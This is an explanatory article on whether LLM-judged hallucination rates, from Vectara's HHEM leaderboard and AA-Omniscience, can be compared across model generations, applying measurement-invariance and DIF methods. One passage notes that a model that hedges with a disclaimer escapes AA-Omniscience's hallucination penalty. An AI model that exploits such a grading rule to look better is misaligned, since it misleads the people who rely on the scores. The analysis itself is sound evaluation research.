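# Whether Automated Hallucination Scores Are Comparable Across Model Generations

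## How a model grades another model for hallucination

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that are false or unsupported by the document they are working from. Several companies publish leaderboards that rank models by how often they do this. Paying people to read thousands of answers from every new model would cost too much, so the companies have a second model, called the judge, grade the answers of the model under test, called the candidate model. The companies use the judge's verdicts to calculate a hallucination rate, which is the share of answers that count as hallucinated, but leaderboards differ in the total they divide by.

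Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has run one of these leaderboards since 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard* contains a copy of Vectara's documentation with the standings of 12 August 2025. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, had a hallucination rate of 14.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released less than two years later, had a rate of 0.7%, a twentyfold improvement if taken at face value.

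The drop in the hallucination rate may mean that Google's newer model makes fewer mistakes than PaLM 2. But the gap would also widen if the judge missed more of the newer model's mistakes than of PaLM 2's, or if the newer model wrote less and so had fewer chances to make them. Its summaries averaged 65 words, compared with 87 for PaLM 2. Whether the drop reflects the models or the grading depends on how the judge treats each answer.

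### Consistency with a source, and truth

Vectara's leaderboard measures factual consistency, meaning whether the supplied source text supports every statement in the answer. It does not measure whether those statements are true. The documentation for Vectara's detector, the *hallucination evaluation model*, gives an example in which the source text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" and the candidate model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer is true but counts as hallucinated because nothing in the source supports it. The false answer "Berlin" would have passed the consistency test.

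Yan makes the same distinction in *Evaluation & Hallucination Detection for Abstractive Summaries*, where a summary that adds correct information from outside the document is accurate but inconsistent. Such an addition is benign, and most readers would not call it a hallucination in the everyday sense.

Giving the judge the article means it only has to compare two texts. Without a reference, it would have to know the truth about everything the candidate might mention, and according to the documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms, anyone who could build such a judge would already have solved the hallucination problem.

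### Vectara's procedure: a summary against its article

Vectara launched the current version of its leaderboard in November 2025, with a private collection of more than 7,700 articles. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and range from a first-person piece about panic attacks to a technical manual's explanation of how a chip boots.

The candidate model receives one article at a time, with instructions to summarise it using only the information in the passage, to infer nothing, and to stay under 20 percent of the original length. If it cannot summarise the text, it is to reply with one fixed sentence to that effect. The article and the summary then go to the judge, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), which outputs a number between 0 and 1. Any summary that scores under 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals drop out of the calculation,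 so that

hallucination rate = summaries scoring under 0.5 ÷ summaries the model actually produced.

In a made-up example, a model refuses 231 of 7,731 articles and summarizes the other 7,500. If 750 of those summaries score under 0.5, its hallucination rate is 10%. Vectara publishes an "answer rate" next to the hallucination rate because a model could otherwise improve its standing by refusing the difficult articles.

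HHEM is a classifier that Vectara trained solely to score whether one text supports another. Sources differ on which version the leaderboard uses. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* identifies it as the company's commercial version. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Vectara, identify it as the free release, HHEM-2.1-Open, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The difference matters for checking the grading independently, because outsiders can download and test only the open release.

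### AA-Omniscience: an answer against a reference answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses the same name for a different measure. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark gives the candidate model a short factual question with no document, search engine or other tools. The subjects include law, medicine, business and software. The model is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark in full in *AA-Omniscience*.

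The judge is a general-purpose language model with a written prompt. It receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate's answer, and returns one of four grades. For example, one benchmark question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not at the right level of detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the candidate replies that it is not certain of the value, the grade is "not attempted", which counts as an abstention.

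Jackson and colleagues then compute

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*),

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the partially correct ones and *a* the abstentions. Correct answers appear nowhere in the formula. Artificial Analysis (2025) explains the rate as a measure of how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge, which is a fair description and a long way from "how often the model is wrong". At launch, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) both answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Since 61% of the questions remained, Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of the whole test and GPT-5 to about 49%.

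This test measures factual correctness by checking whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. The reference answers have not been perfect. When Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark, it corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors.

The two leaderboards can rank the same models in opposite orders. In Vectara's August 2025 standings, GPT-5 at its high setting had a hallucination rate of 1.4%, compared with 4.8% for Grok 4, but GPT-5 looked worse than Grok 4 on AA-Omniscience. For this pair of models, at least, Vectara's summarisation rate was not the "good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall" described in the documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms.

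### The choices inside a score

Any automated hallucination score involves the same handful of decisions, and the two leaderboards settle most of them differently.

| Decision | Vectara's leaderboard | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| What the candidate receives | An article to summarise | A question, with no documents or tools |
| Type of judge | Trained detector | Prompted language model |
| What the judge compares | Summary with article | Answer with reference answer |
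| Unit of grading | Whole summary | Whole short answer |
| What counts as hallucinated | Score under 0.5 | Grade of "incorrect" |
| Denominator | Summaries the candidate produced | Questions it did not answer correctly |

**Detector or prompted judge.** A trained detector can be very small. HHEM-2.1-Open has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of what a frontier model has, and takes little compute to run on every summary. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* argues that prompted judges are slow and expensive, and warns of an "echo chamber" when one language model assesses the output of a similar one. Vectara has a commercial interest in detectors, but the concern is still worth testing properly.

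Large prompted judges agree with people better than trained detectors do. Tamber and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on four collections of summaries that human annotators had already labelled. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of truly hallucinated summaries that the judge flags) and specificity (the share of truly consistent ones that it passes). Guessing scores 50%. When grading whole summaries, HHEM-2.1-Open averaged 65.8% across the four collections, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 77.4% with the better of two prompts. But a trained detector beat a prompted general-purpose model of the same size. Bespoke-MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.5%, and Qwen-2.5 7B scored 65.7% at best. The makers of one collection picked its articles partly because detectors including HHEM disagreed about them, which probably lowers HHEM's average.

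Tamber and colleagues built a hybrid called FaithJudge, a prompted judge whose prompt includes other summaries of the same article, with people's annotations of the hallucinations in them. On the hardest of the four collections, its best version reached 84.0%, while no judge without such examples exceeded 68.8%. The method requires people to first annotate summaries of every article in the test. Other operators use several judges to avoid depending on a single one. FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard that also grades answers against supplied documents, combines the verdicts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

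**Whole answers or separate claims.** A judge can give one verdict on a whole summary or check each of its claims separately. If one of a summary's ten claims is unsupported, whole-answer grading counts the summary as hallucinated, just as it would if all ten were unsupported, while claim-by-claim grading records an error rate of 10%. Neither method is reliably more accurate. In the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM-2.1-Open's average slightly, to 67.1%, while GPT-4o's fell to 73.0%, though GPT-4o's prompt also changed, so the splitting may not explain the whole drop. Vectara's leaderboard grades whole summaries, so a summary's length affects its score.

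HHEM outputs a continuous score, but the cutoff at 0.5 discards most of that information. Summaries scoring 0.02 and 0.49 both count as hallucinated, while one scoring 0.51 counts as clean. If a new generation of models wrote in a way that raised scores by a few hundredths, without any change in how well the articles supported the summaries, every summary just below the cutoff would move above it.

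A prompted judge follows written rules instead of a numerical cut-off, and in AA-Omniscience those rules are not entirely consistent. The grading prompt that Jackson and colleagues print requires numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, but one of its own examples accepts a height of 1.75 metres against a reference of 1.73. Elsewhere, "100.2 million" is correct against "100 million", yet "28.1 million" against a reference of 28 million is only partially correct because it gives more detail than the question required. Another judge could grade such cases differently. Moving an answer from "partial" to "correct" only shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, whereas moving one from "correct" to "incorrect" adds a hallucination.

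The prompt also has a rule for hedged guesses: an answer that disclaims knowledge and then offers two possible names counts as not attempted, even when one of the names is right. A model that has learned to open with a disclaimer therefore avoids the penalty that the same guess would receive without one.

Vectara divides by the number of summaries a model produced, while Artificial Analysis divides by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, so a 10% rate from one is not equivalent to a 10% rate from the other. Either rate can change even if the number of false statements stays the same. Vectara has also changed its own denominator. Its older leaderboard started with 1,000 documents and counted only the 831 that every model had summarised, while its newer one counts, for each model, all the articles that model summarised.

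### Four premises behind a comparison of generations

A model generation is a group of models released in the same period and sharing traits such as answer length, style and the use of written-out reasoning. Anyone who concludes from a leaderboard that a newer generation hallucinates less than an older one relies on four premises:

1. The score counts the same thing for both models.
2. The judge errs at the same rates on both models' answers.
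3. The judge, its prompt and the test set are the same for both measurements.
4. The gap exceeds sampling noise, the variation that comes from testing on one limited set of articles or questions and not another.

If all four premises hold and the judge does better than chance, the ranking is sound, although a judge that errs equally often on both models will understate the gap between them. If any premise fails, the newer model may still be better, but the leaderboard is no longer good evidence that it is. The following sections test these premises.

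Sampling noise is too small to explain the gap between PaLM 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 831 documents, their rates amount to about 117 hallucinated summaries for PaLM 2 and about 6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the two sets of summaries were independent samples, the gap of 13.4 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 2.4 points. In the same table, GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1.9% and GPT-4 at 1.8% differ by about one summary, so their order isn't meaningful. Artificial Analysis has checked a different kind of noise. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found that their overall scores barely changed. This test measures the randomness in a model's answers to a fixed list of questions, but not how much the scores depend on which questions were chosen.

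The grading set-up was also the same for the two Google models, since the August 2025 table used the same HHEM version, documents and prompt for both. Across editions of a leaderboard, the set-up may differ. GPT-5 scored between 1.4% and 4.9% in that table, depending on its reasoning setting, and above 10% three months later, after Vectara had introduced longer and harder articles and a new prompt. On the other leaderboard, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. These figures come from different versions of the benchmark. The revised version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, has different questions and a different grading model, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two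 versions are not directly comparable.

The leaderboard table gives little information about what the score counts or how often HHEM errs. It shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote summaries a quarter shorter than PaLM 2's, so "a hallucinated summary" covers less text for Gemini than for PaLM 2. It doesn't show whether HHEM misses the same share of errors in both models' summaries. Checking that would require people to read summaries from each model and compare their own verdicts with HHEM's. There is some reason to expect a difference, because the training data of HHEM-2.1-Open included RAGTruth, according to Tamber and colleagues. RAGTruth is a collection of annotated answers from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which date from about the same time as PaLM 2. Vectara keeps the other details of the training confidential.

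## What measurement invariance requires

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone ranked language models. When two groups of people take the same test and one group scores higher, the groups may really differ, or the test may work differently for each. Measurement invariance is the property that rules out the second explanation. It holds when people with the same true level of whatever the test measures have the same chances of each possible score, whichever group they belong to:

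P(score | true level, group) = P(score | true level),

where the vertical bar means "given". Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, credits this definition to the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh and proves that it has an equivalent form: for anyone who already knows a person's true level, the person's group carries no further information about the score. On a hallucination leaderboard, the judge would have to be as likely to flag a hallucinated answer from a 2026 model as one from a 2023 model, and as likely to pass a consistent one.

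### Measuring height with a questionnaire

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, imagine that rulers don't exist and a psychologist has to measure height by questionnaire. One item is about having trouble reaching the upper shelves in a library. A man and a woman of equal height have equal trouble, so the item is invariant between the sexes. Another item reads "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman who is tall for a woman agrees because she pictures a women's team, while a man of the same height disagrees because he is short for a man. Their answers differ despite their equal height, so the item has differential item functioning (DIF), the psychometric term for a failure of invariance on a single item.

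On average, men will still report less trouble with the shelves than women because men are taller. Psychometricians call a score gap that comes from a real difference between groups "impact". Impact and DIF can produce identical gaps in average scores, so telling them apart requires comparing men and women of the same height. Likewise, telling them apart in hallucination scores requires comparing model generations at the same true level of hallucination.

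The basketball item measures height relative to one's own sex, because a man and a woman who are each one standard deviation taller than the average for their sex are equally likely to agree with it. A judge or a human annotator could similarly hold each answer to the standard usual for models of its time. The grades might then rank the 2023 models correctly among themselves, and the 2026 models too, but the two sets of grades would not be on the same scale.

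### Four levels of invariance

For numerical scores, researchers usually test invariance with the one-factor model:

*X* = α + λξ + ε.

*X* is the score on one item, and ξ is the true level. The loading λ is how many points the score rises when the true level rises by one unit. The intercept α is the expected score when ξ is zero, and the residual ε covers everything else that affects the score. In Vectara's case, *X* would be HHEM's score for a summary of one article, and ξ would be how well the article supports the summary.

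Researchers fit the model to several items in both groups at once. They then constrain more of its parameters to be equal across the groups at each step and check whether the model still fits the data. These steps define four levels of invariance.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors, and which items belong to each | The structure of the test, but no scores |
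| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Covariances and regression slopes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts α | Average true levels |
| Strict | Also the variance of the residuals ε | Chances of falling above or below a cutoff |

If configural invariance fails, the scores reflect different things in the two groups. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, rules out any comparison of the scores in that case. Configural invariance would fail for a judge if its scores followed factual support in older models' summaries but mostly followed something else, such as length, in newer models' summaries.

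With metric invariance, a one-unit rise in the true level means the same thing in both groups. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which applies these levels of invariance to the European Social Survey, explains that covariances and regression coefficients can then be compared. On a leaderboard, this would support a claim that longer articles hurt factual support equally in both generations, but not a claim that one generation has better factual support than the other, because the intercepts could still differ.

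The reason is simple algebra. Averaging the equation over each group removes the residuals, which average zero, and subtracting one average from the other gives

gap in average scores = (α for newer − α for older) + λ × (true gap).

The observed gap equals λ times the true gap only if the first term is zero. Suppose λ is 0.1 and both generations have an average true level of 5. If α is 0.20 for older models and 0.26 for newer ones, their average scores are 0.70 and 0.76. The newer models appear to have improved although their factual support has not changed. Better-supported summaries still score higher within each generation, so checking either generation alone would not reveal the problem. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*, a study of patients with psychotic illness, accordingly treats scalar invariance as the minimum for comparing averages.

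Meredith found this kind of failure in a real data set: 12 cognitive tests that 86 women and 71 men had taken at about age 53. When he required the three underlying abilities to explain every difference between the sexes, the model fitted poorly (p = 0.002). It fitted well (p = 0.18) when he allowed individual tests to have sex differences of their own. One of these was a test of general information, and Meredith attributed its difference to the men's higher level of education. A comparison of the two groups' abilities based on that test alone would have partly reflected their education.

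*Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* notes that most studies skip strict invariance, since unequal residuals do not affect how one interprets a difference in averages. But Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score under 0.5, so it also depends on how spread out the scores are. Suppose slightly flawed summaries score 0.6 on average in both generations, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one generation and 0.2 in the other. About 16% of the first generation's summaries would fall under the cutoff, compared with about 31% of the second's, even with equal loadings and intercepts. Meredith raises the same worry about hiring, where equally qualified people have different chances of getting the job if test scores are noisier for one group of applicants.

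### Testing yes/no verdicts

Both leaderboards reduce each answer to a yes/no outcome. For such outcomes, DIF is a difference in the odds of a "yes" between groups with the same true level. Uniform DIF favours one group by the same odds ratio at every true level. With non-uniform DIF, the size or even the direction of the advantage depends on the level.

Suppose human annotators have labelled 200 answers from older models and 200 from newer ones, and half of each set is hallucinated. The judge then grades all 400, with these made-up results:

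| Human label | Older: flagged | Older: passed | Newer: flagged | Newer: passed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 2.67 |
| Consistent | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 1.00 |

Among hallucinated answers, the odds of a flag are 80 to 20, or 4, for older models and 60 to 40, or 1.5, for newer ones, so the odds ratio is 2.67. Among consistent answers, the judge flags both generations at the same rate.

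Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, set out a way to combine such strata (groups of cases with the same true level) into one odds ratio. In each stratum, the analyst multiplies the older models' flagged answers by the newer models' passed ones and divides by the stratum's total, then does the same for the opposite pair of cells. The pooled ratio is the sum of the first set of results over the sum of the second:

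(80×40/200 + 10×90/200) ÷ (20×60/200 + 90×10/200) = 20.5 ÷ 10.5 = 1.95.

The accompanying significance test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance alone would rarely produce so large an imbalance. But the odds ratio of 1.95 describes neither stratum, because the bias is non-uniform. All of it is in the hallucinated answers, where the judge misses 40 of the newer models' errors and only 20 of the older models', which would make the newer models look better than they are. If the judge had also flagged 40 of the older models' consistent answers and 20 of the newer models', the odds ratio would have been 2.67 in both strata and the bias would have been uniform.

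Pooling can also hide a bias completely. If the hallucinated row stays the same but the judge flags 10 consistent answers from older models and 30 from newer ones, the pooled ratio is exactly 1.0. The two biases cancel, although the judge treats the generations differently in both strata. Dorans and Holland (1992) report in *DIF Detection and Description* that the Educational Testing Service uses Mantel–Haenszel to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Standardization averages differences in percentages instead of comparing odds. In the original example, the differences are 20 and 0 points, which average 10 with equal weights. This average is easier to read than a ratio of 1.95, but it can also hide opposite biases.

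Logistic regression avoids the problem by giving the non-uniform part its own term:

log odds of a flag = b₀ + b₁(hallucinated) + b₂(older) + b₃(hallucinated × older).

Each variable in brackets is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. If b₃ is zero, b₂ measures uniform DIF; otherwise, the bias depends on whether the answer is hallucinated. In the original example, b₂ is 0 and b₃ is 0.98, the natural logarithm of 2.67.

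The standard error of b₃ is 0.57, however, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. If the table's percentages are the judge's true rates, the bias is non-uniform by definition. But an analyst with only these 400 labels could show that the judge was biased and could not show, at the usual 5% threshold, that the bias was confined to hallucinated answers. With four times as many labels and the same percentages, the p-value would fall below 0.001. A serious test of a judge therefore needs well over a thousand labelled answers, and more if hallucinations are rare. At a hallucination rate of 5%, annotators would have to read 8,000 answers from a model to find 400 hallucinated ones.

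### From test-takers to answers

In this example, the answer takes the place of the person, and the model generation takes the place of the group. The item is the article or question together with the judge that grades the answer to it. The true level is whether the answer is hallucinated under the leaderboard's own definition. The definition has to be the leaderboard's own because annotators may be more forgiving. If they accepted true statements that the source doesn't contain, and newer models made more such statements, a judge that applied Vectara's rule correctly would seem biased against newer models.

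Invariance also depends on which groups are compared. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not after each sex is split by age. Similarly, a judge could treat 2024 and 2026 models alike overall while treating the reasoning models among them differently.

Exam researchers rarely know anyone's true ability, so they usually match people on their total test score. This works if most of the items are fair, because a biased item then stands out from the rest. It fails when every item is biased in the same direction, because the total score is then biased too. A leaderboard is close to this worst case. One judge grades every article, so any bias it has toward one model generation's writing can affect every item. Matching answers by the judge's own scores would then hide the bias that the analyst is looking for.

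The true level therefore has to come from a source other than the judge. One option is human labels, provided that the annotators apply the same standard to both generations and, ideally, don't know which model wrote each output. Another is a set of anchor items whose correct verdict is not in doubt. On AA-Omniscience, for example, an answer of "24.8" is clearly correct when the reference answer is 24.8. Researchers can also create anchors by planting a known error in a faithful summary. Such anchors take little work to create, but they tend to be easy cases, and a judge that handles them equally well for both generations may still treat subtle errors differently.

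A judge can be consistent or accurate without being invariant. It is reliable if it gives the same verdicts when someone repeats the grading, so a judge that returned the table above on every run would be perfectly reliable and still biased. Accuracy is how often its verdicts are right. The judge in the example has a balanced accuracy of 85% on older models and 75% on newer ones, but a validation study that mixed the two generations would report 80% and hide the difference. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee invariance either. A judge that caught 80% of errors and passed 90% of consistent answers for one generation, but caught 90% and passed 80% for the other, would score 85% on both without being invariant. A mediocre judge is still invariant if it catches errors and passes consistent answers at the same rates for every model.

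### Studies of language models

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models by comparing people with GPT-4 on a standard 60-item personality questionnaire. The researchers gave it to GPT-4 100 times, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and used published results from 470 people. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, should reflect open-mindedness. For people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation in their answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%.

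A gap like this in the loadings would be a failure at the metric level, though the comparison is only an illustration, not a formal test. Sühr and colleagues estimated GPT-4's loadings with principal component analysis, a simpler method than the step-by-step fitting described above, and had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. The remaining variation came from repeated runs of one model, which is odd to compare with variation among 470 different people. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a familiar score means the same thing in a new population.

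Sühr and colleagues also doubt that invariance holds between language models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Extra training in law would raise a model's average without making the model more intelligent in general, so the same average can reflect different abilities in differently trained models. AA-Omniscience also combines several subjects, so a lower hallucination rate there could come from better behaviour in one of them.

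Closer to the question of judges, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven models in that role, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Item response theory is the branch of psychometrics that models the chance of each response as a function of the true level. For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, they use the graded response model:

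P(rating of *k* or higher) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*ₖ))).

θ is the quality of the text under evaluation. The discrimination *a* measures how sharply the ratings respond to quality, and the threshold *b*ₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving at least *k*. In this design, each version of the judge's prompt plays the part of an item. Choi and colleagues made three altered versions of each prompt, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, and estimated separate values of *a* and *b*ₖ for every version.

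A judge had to meet two requirements before it was compared with people. The first was prompt consistency, meaning that how precisely a rating indicates quality should vary by less than 10% between prompt versions. The second was a reliability of at least 0.7, meaning that at least 70% of the variance in the estimated qualities should reflect real differences between texts. No judge met both requirements on every criterion. The most relevant results here are the consistency ratings in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries from 2021, on which only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout met both. GPT-4o mini had adequate reliability, but its prompt variation was 92%. The other four judges had reliabilities of only 0.55 to 0.66, although the paper's text describes reliability on SummEval as high across all criteria.

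Choi and colleagues then compared the judges with human annotators by measuring the gap in estimated quality between texts given the top rating and those given the bottom rating. On SummEval's consistency criterion, this gap was 1.29 to 2.20 times as large for the judges as for the humans, so the same rating means different things from a judge and from a person.

Estimating separate values of *a* and *b*ₖ for older and newer models' answers would turn this into a test of model generations. Different thresholds alone would indicate uniform DIF, and different discriminations would indicate non-uniform DIF. The test would also need human labels or anchors to fix θ, because Choi and colleagues infer θ from the judge's own ratings. If a judge overrated fluent writing under every version of the prompt, the statistical model would record fluent answers as better, and the reliability figure might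 still look good.

A judge might favour one model generation if the judge's scores also reflect a second quantity that differs between generations, a common account of test bias that Borsboom and colleagues discuss. Length is an obvious candidate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had three language models and 151 people rate how verbose other models' answers were, with verbosity defined as unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, and the human ratings at only 0.44. Much of this gap may come from noise in the human ratings rather than from judges counting words where people assess padding. The human ratings had a reliability of just 0.31, and the standard correction for that raises their correlation to about 0.79.

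Sühr and colleagues compare a model with people, Choi and colleagues compare prompts, and Contreras compares models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. None of these three studies tests whether a judge treats equally hallucinated answers from older and newer models alike. They show that the methods work on language models and that invariance can fail in practice, but not how large the failure is on any hallucination leaderboard.

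### Whether something weaker would do

One objection is that the statistics assume random samples of people, while language models are few, closely related and not randomly sampled. Sühr and colleagues concede much of this. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many derive from a handful of pretrained ones, and nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. Rapid progress makes the population even harder to define.

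The number of models a study needs depends on its claim. Testing whether HHEM treats Gemini 2.0 Flash and PaLM 2 alike requires only a large sample of those two models' summaries, and there are plenty of those. A claim about "newer models" in general requires many models, because a thousand answers from one model are still evidence about one model. Contreras therefore weighted the data so that each of the 25 models counted once, and repeated the analysis with each of the 17 developers left out in turn. Most of the results barely changed. But without OpenAI's four models, the questionnaire's verbosity factor had a similarity of only 0.61 to the original, where 0.95 or more counts as equivalent. A study of generations should also repeat its analysis without each developer, since a bias that disappears when one developer's models are left out is specific to that developer.

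A second objection is that full invariance is too strict, because psychologists often accept partial invariance, in which only some items behave alike across groups. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites work suggesting that two items per factor with equal intercepts can be enough for unbiased comparisons of averages, and a simulation in which such comparisons remained valid with up to 80% of the items non-invariant. When some of the study's own items failed the invariance test, the analysis let their intercepts differ between parents and adolescents and kept the rest equal.

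This solution could work for a leaderboard, but only if its operator identifies the sound items. The method succeeds because the statistical model uses the sound items to set the scale and corrects for the others. A hallucination rate counts all items without correction, so the faulty ones affect the result. An operator could use human labels to find the kinds of article on which the judge treats both generations alike, and then base the comparison on those. Such items would also help to link scores after a change of judge. But the approach fails if the judge's bias affects every kind of article, because no items would be sound.

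Finally, leaderboard users may care only about the order of the models, and rankings are often more stable than scores. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully without being measurements in the strict sense. They cite research on image classifiers in which new test sets substantially changed the models' accuracy but not their order. They add that this stability holds only among models trained on the same data, which is not true of models from different companies and years.

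Using stable rankings to defend the judge has a more basic problem. The image studies changed the test set and scored the answers against fixed labels. On Vectara's leaderboard the judge, HHEM, produces the labels, so if it missed more of the newer models' errors, it would probably do the same on a fresh set of articles. The ranking would stay the same, but it could be wrong both times. A modest bias wouldn't reverse the ranking if the true gap between models were large, but how large the gap must be depends on the judge's error rates for each generation.

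## How a judge's errors distort the gap between two models

The bias needed to reverse a ranking can be calculated from a formula for the observed hallucination rate, where *p* is the model's true rate.

The judge flags hallucinated answers that it catches and consistent answers that it mistakes for hallucinated ones. The caught hallucinations make up sensitivity × *p* of all answers. Consistent answers make up 1 − *p*, and the judge wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity, the false-alarm rate. Adding the two gives

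observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

This formula applies to Vectara's rate, which is a share of all the summaries a model wrote. For AA-Omniscience, it applies to the share of all questions graded "incorrect", but not to the published hallucination rate, whose denominator also depends on the judge's verdicts.

### Equal error rates shrink the gap

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% for two models whose true rates are 10% and 12%. The observed rates are 11.7% and 13.4%. Both are too high, but the order is right, and the gap of 2 points has shrunk to 1.7. Subtracting one model's formula from the other's shows why:

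observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap.

The factor in brackets is Youden's index, *J*, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, so any judge that beats chance keeps the sign of the gap but can shrink its size severely. HHEM-2.1-Open averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy in the tests by Tamber and colleagues, which would reduce a true gap of 10 points to a measured gap of about 3.

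### Unequal error rates can reverse the gap

Now let the judge catch only 60% of the newer model's hallucinations and leave everything else the same.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 10% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 97% | 97% |
| Caught hallucinations, share of all answers | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| False alarms, share of all answers | 2.7% | 2.6% |
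| Observed rate | 11.7% | 9.8% |

The newer model hallucinates more and ranks better. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits such a gap into two parts. The first is the true gap shrunk by the older model's *J*, here 0.87 × 2 = +1.7 points. The second comes from the change in error rates:

change in sensitivity × *p* of the newer model + change in false-alarm rate × (1 − *p* of the newer model).

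In this example, the second part is −30 points × 0.12, or −3.6 points, and the two parts add up to the observed −1.9 points. The order of the models reverses whenever the second part has the opposite sign from the first and is larger in size. Here, a sensitivity below about 75% for the newer model would reverse it. A drop in the false-alarm rate from 3% to 1% would also just reverse it, because false alarms apply to the 88% of answers that are consistent.

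A judge's sensitivity can differ between two models even when the models' names are hidden from it. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant errors and 50% of subtle ones, whichever model makes them. If eight in nine of the older model's errors are blatant and only two in nine of the newer model's are, its sensitivity is 90% for the older model and 60% for the newer one. Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote wouldn't remove this difference. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that voting raises the chance of a correct verdict if it is above 50% and lowers it if it is below. With three independent verdicts per answer, the judge would catch 99% of the blatant errors and still only half of the subtle ones, so the difference in sensitivity would grow from 30 points to 33.

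Li found a case where a judge reversed the ranking of two customer-service agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. An automatic check of the final database put GPT-4o 9 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks. GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and the judge cited it in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude conversations that had passed the database check. The database check doesn't cover this rule, so the judge was applying a stricter standard, which lowered Claude's score. The three other judges ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the gap.

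### False alarms at low rates

As models improve and hallucinate less, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, about 23% of its flags are false when the true hallucination rate is 10%. That share rises to 52% at a true rate of 3% and 77% at 1%. The observed rate can't fall below 3%, because the judge would flag 3% of answers even if a model never hallucinated. If a model halves its true rate from 2% to 1%, its observed rate on the leaderboard falls only from 4.7% to 3.9%.

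Companies that use model judges on live products have run into this problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited posts. If that share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false, so the company tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), on judges at the education company MagicSchool, reports that when failures are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real failures.

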